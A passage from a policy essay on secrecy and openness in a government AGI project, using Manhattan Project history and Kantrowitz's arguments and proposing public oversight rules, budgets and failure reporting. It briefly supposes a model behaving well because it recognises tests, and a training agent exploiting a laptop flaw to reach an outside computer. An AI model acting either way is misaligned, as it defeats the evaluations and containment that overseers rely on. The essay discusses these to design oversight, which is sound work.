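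Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they did the calculations and concluded that it would not. The essay predicts similar arguments about AGI, based less on calculation and more on speculation. A model might also behave well during tests because it recognised them as tests, and a small team under pressure could miss this. Ten thousand outside researchers would be more likely to notice if they could use the model.

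The same small group would hold great power even if the AI worked perfectly. Its members could use it against political opponents, or to protect themselves from later investigations. The essay predicts that a project's leaders would tell the president early, so that he would see a whistleblower as a traitor rather than someone reporting a danger. Congress would learn of the project late, if at all, and voters could not consent to it or object.

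The Manhattan Project gives some support to this fear. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman asked about the project's huge factories, and the war secretary persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Truman learned what the factories were for only after he became president. A few congressional leaders were told about the project in 1944 because it needed money, but most members voted for the funds without knowing their purpose.

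Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer at Dartmouth College, made a broader case against secret research in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of money, politics or prestige. Outsiders can attack a cherished error in journals and meetings when science is open, but in a secret project the critic has to win a political fight, often against the people who control access.

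He also thought that secrecy corrupts an organisation slowly, as staff see that colleagues who misuse secrecy get ahead. A new organisation staffed by people from open universities might work well for a few years before this happened. That would explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded in secret when a permanent secret agency might not.

Critics accept that secrecy does harm but doubt that the harm must keep growing. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without an obvious collapse in quality, and private companies routinely develop successful products in secret. Kantrowitz gave few examples, and he admitted that scientists like him start with a bias towards openness. Defenders of his view can answer that competition hurts a badly run company much faster than a badly run secret agency.

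Codebreaking, one of Kantrowitz's own examples, supports both sides. An NSA director had objected to open research on codes because a few mathematicians might discover things that foreign governments had missed. Kantrowitz replied that they might also discover things the NSA had missed. But when IBM designed an encryption standard in the 1970s, the NSA knew of a powerful method of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. IBM's researchers knew of it too, having found it themselves.

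Kantrowitz's practical suggestion holds up better against the criticism than his theory of decay does. He wanted the government to fund "uncoupled" open research, in which people with no access to the secret programme would study the same scientific questions. In AI, researchers without access to the government's own models could publish ways to detect a deceptive model. Even Teller came to favour more openness, and in *Secrecy in Science* (1987) he quoted the physicist Niels Bohr's view that secrecy suits dictatorships and openness suits democracies.

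Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He thinks the short-term effects of openness are mostly good, but the long-term effects are much harder to predict. If the choices are separate, a government could keep some parts of a central AI project secret and make others public, rather than copy either the secret Manhattan Project or the public Apollo programme.

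### A mixed design

Congress could create a project that kept its model weights secret but made its existence, budget, rules of use and serious failures public. The Army did something similar three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when it published a general account of the atomic project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The account set out what scientists could discuss and left out how to build the weapon.

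The Energy Department would supervise the AI project, and companies would do most of the research. Only a small group would have direct access to the weights. Thousands of other vetted researchers could query the model through a monitored connection at a secure site, but could not copy it. The safety board, a special inspector general and a few technical advisers chosen by Congress would have a legal right to enter every part of the project. An official who wanted to revoke any of their clearances would have to give Congress written reasons.

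Technical staff could stop a training run for a few hours. The board could extend the halt, and the president could also order one. Congress would approve the funding each year and publish how much went to capabilities, security and safety. Outsiders would then notice if the safety budget shrank, whereas they could not tell that privacy research had ended after Total Information Awareness moved into the secret budget.

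The public rules would list what the model could never do, such as monitor domestic political opponents, and who had to approve its use in weapons or cyberattacks. Individual operations would stay secret, but the inspector general would check them against the rules and publish the number of breaches.

The law would have to define a serious failure in advance. The definition could include theft of weights, an AI system acting outside its permitted network, an injury, or a breach of the rules of use. For example, if an agent in training used a flaw in a maintenance laptop to reach an outside computer, an engineer would stop the run and the board would hear within hours. The congressional committees would get a full report within three days. Within 30 days the project would publish a summary of what the agent did, how long staff took to notice and whether anyone was harmed. The details of the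 flaw would remain secret until engineers had fixed it. The board would vote on whether training could resume.

One way this design could fail is that people can copy a model by using it, through distillation. Researchers have also recovered parts of a commercial model by sending it questions. Nevo said there was no reliable defence against such methods once a model was online. The secure sites and monitoring would help, but giving more researchers access to find errors would also increase the number of people who could steal the model. The project might have to delay outside access to its newest model, even though that model most needs checking.

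Officials who wanted to avoid embarrassment could also classify a failure as a vulnerability and publish nothing. They could treat the agent's whole escape this way because it involved a flaw in a security system. To prevent this, Congress could let the board, rather than the project's managers, decide whether to delay a summary, and set a limit on the delay. The board would still depend on staff to report the event.

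A president might ignore the board in a crisis. If intelligence suggested that China was weeks from AGI, government lawyers could argue that Congress cannot restrict the commander in chief, as they secretly did after 2001 to justify warrantless surveillance. A public rule requiring the board's approval would not stop him, but it would make his decision harder to hide, because the engineers would know he had broken the rule and could go to the inspector general or Congress.

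The published information would help rivals somewhat. Soviet scientists translated and studied Smyth's account. If China's leaders read a report that an American model had escaped its network, they would learn that the model was capable of doing so and might decide to spend more. They would also have a warning that their own models could do the same.

Finally, if the law covered only one named project, officials could avoid it by having an intelligence agency train a similar model under another name, with a classified budget and no board. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the rules to any agency's model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would also have to keep lowering that threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.
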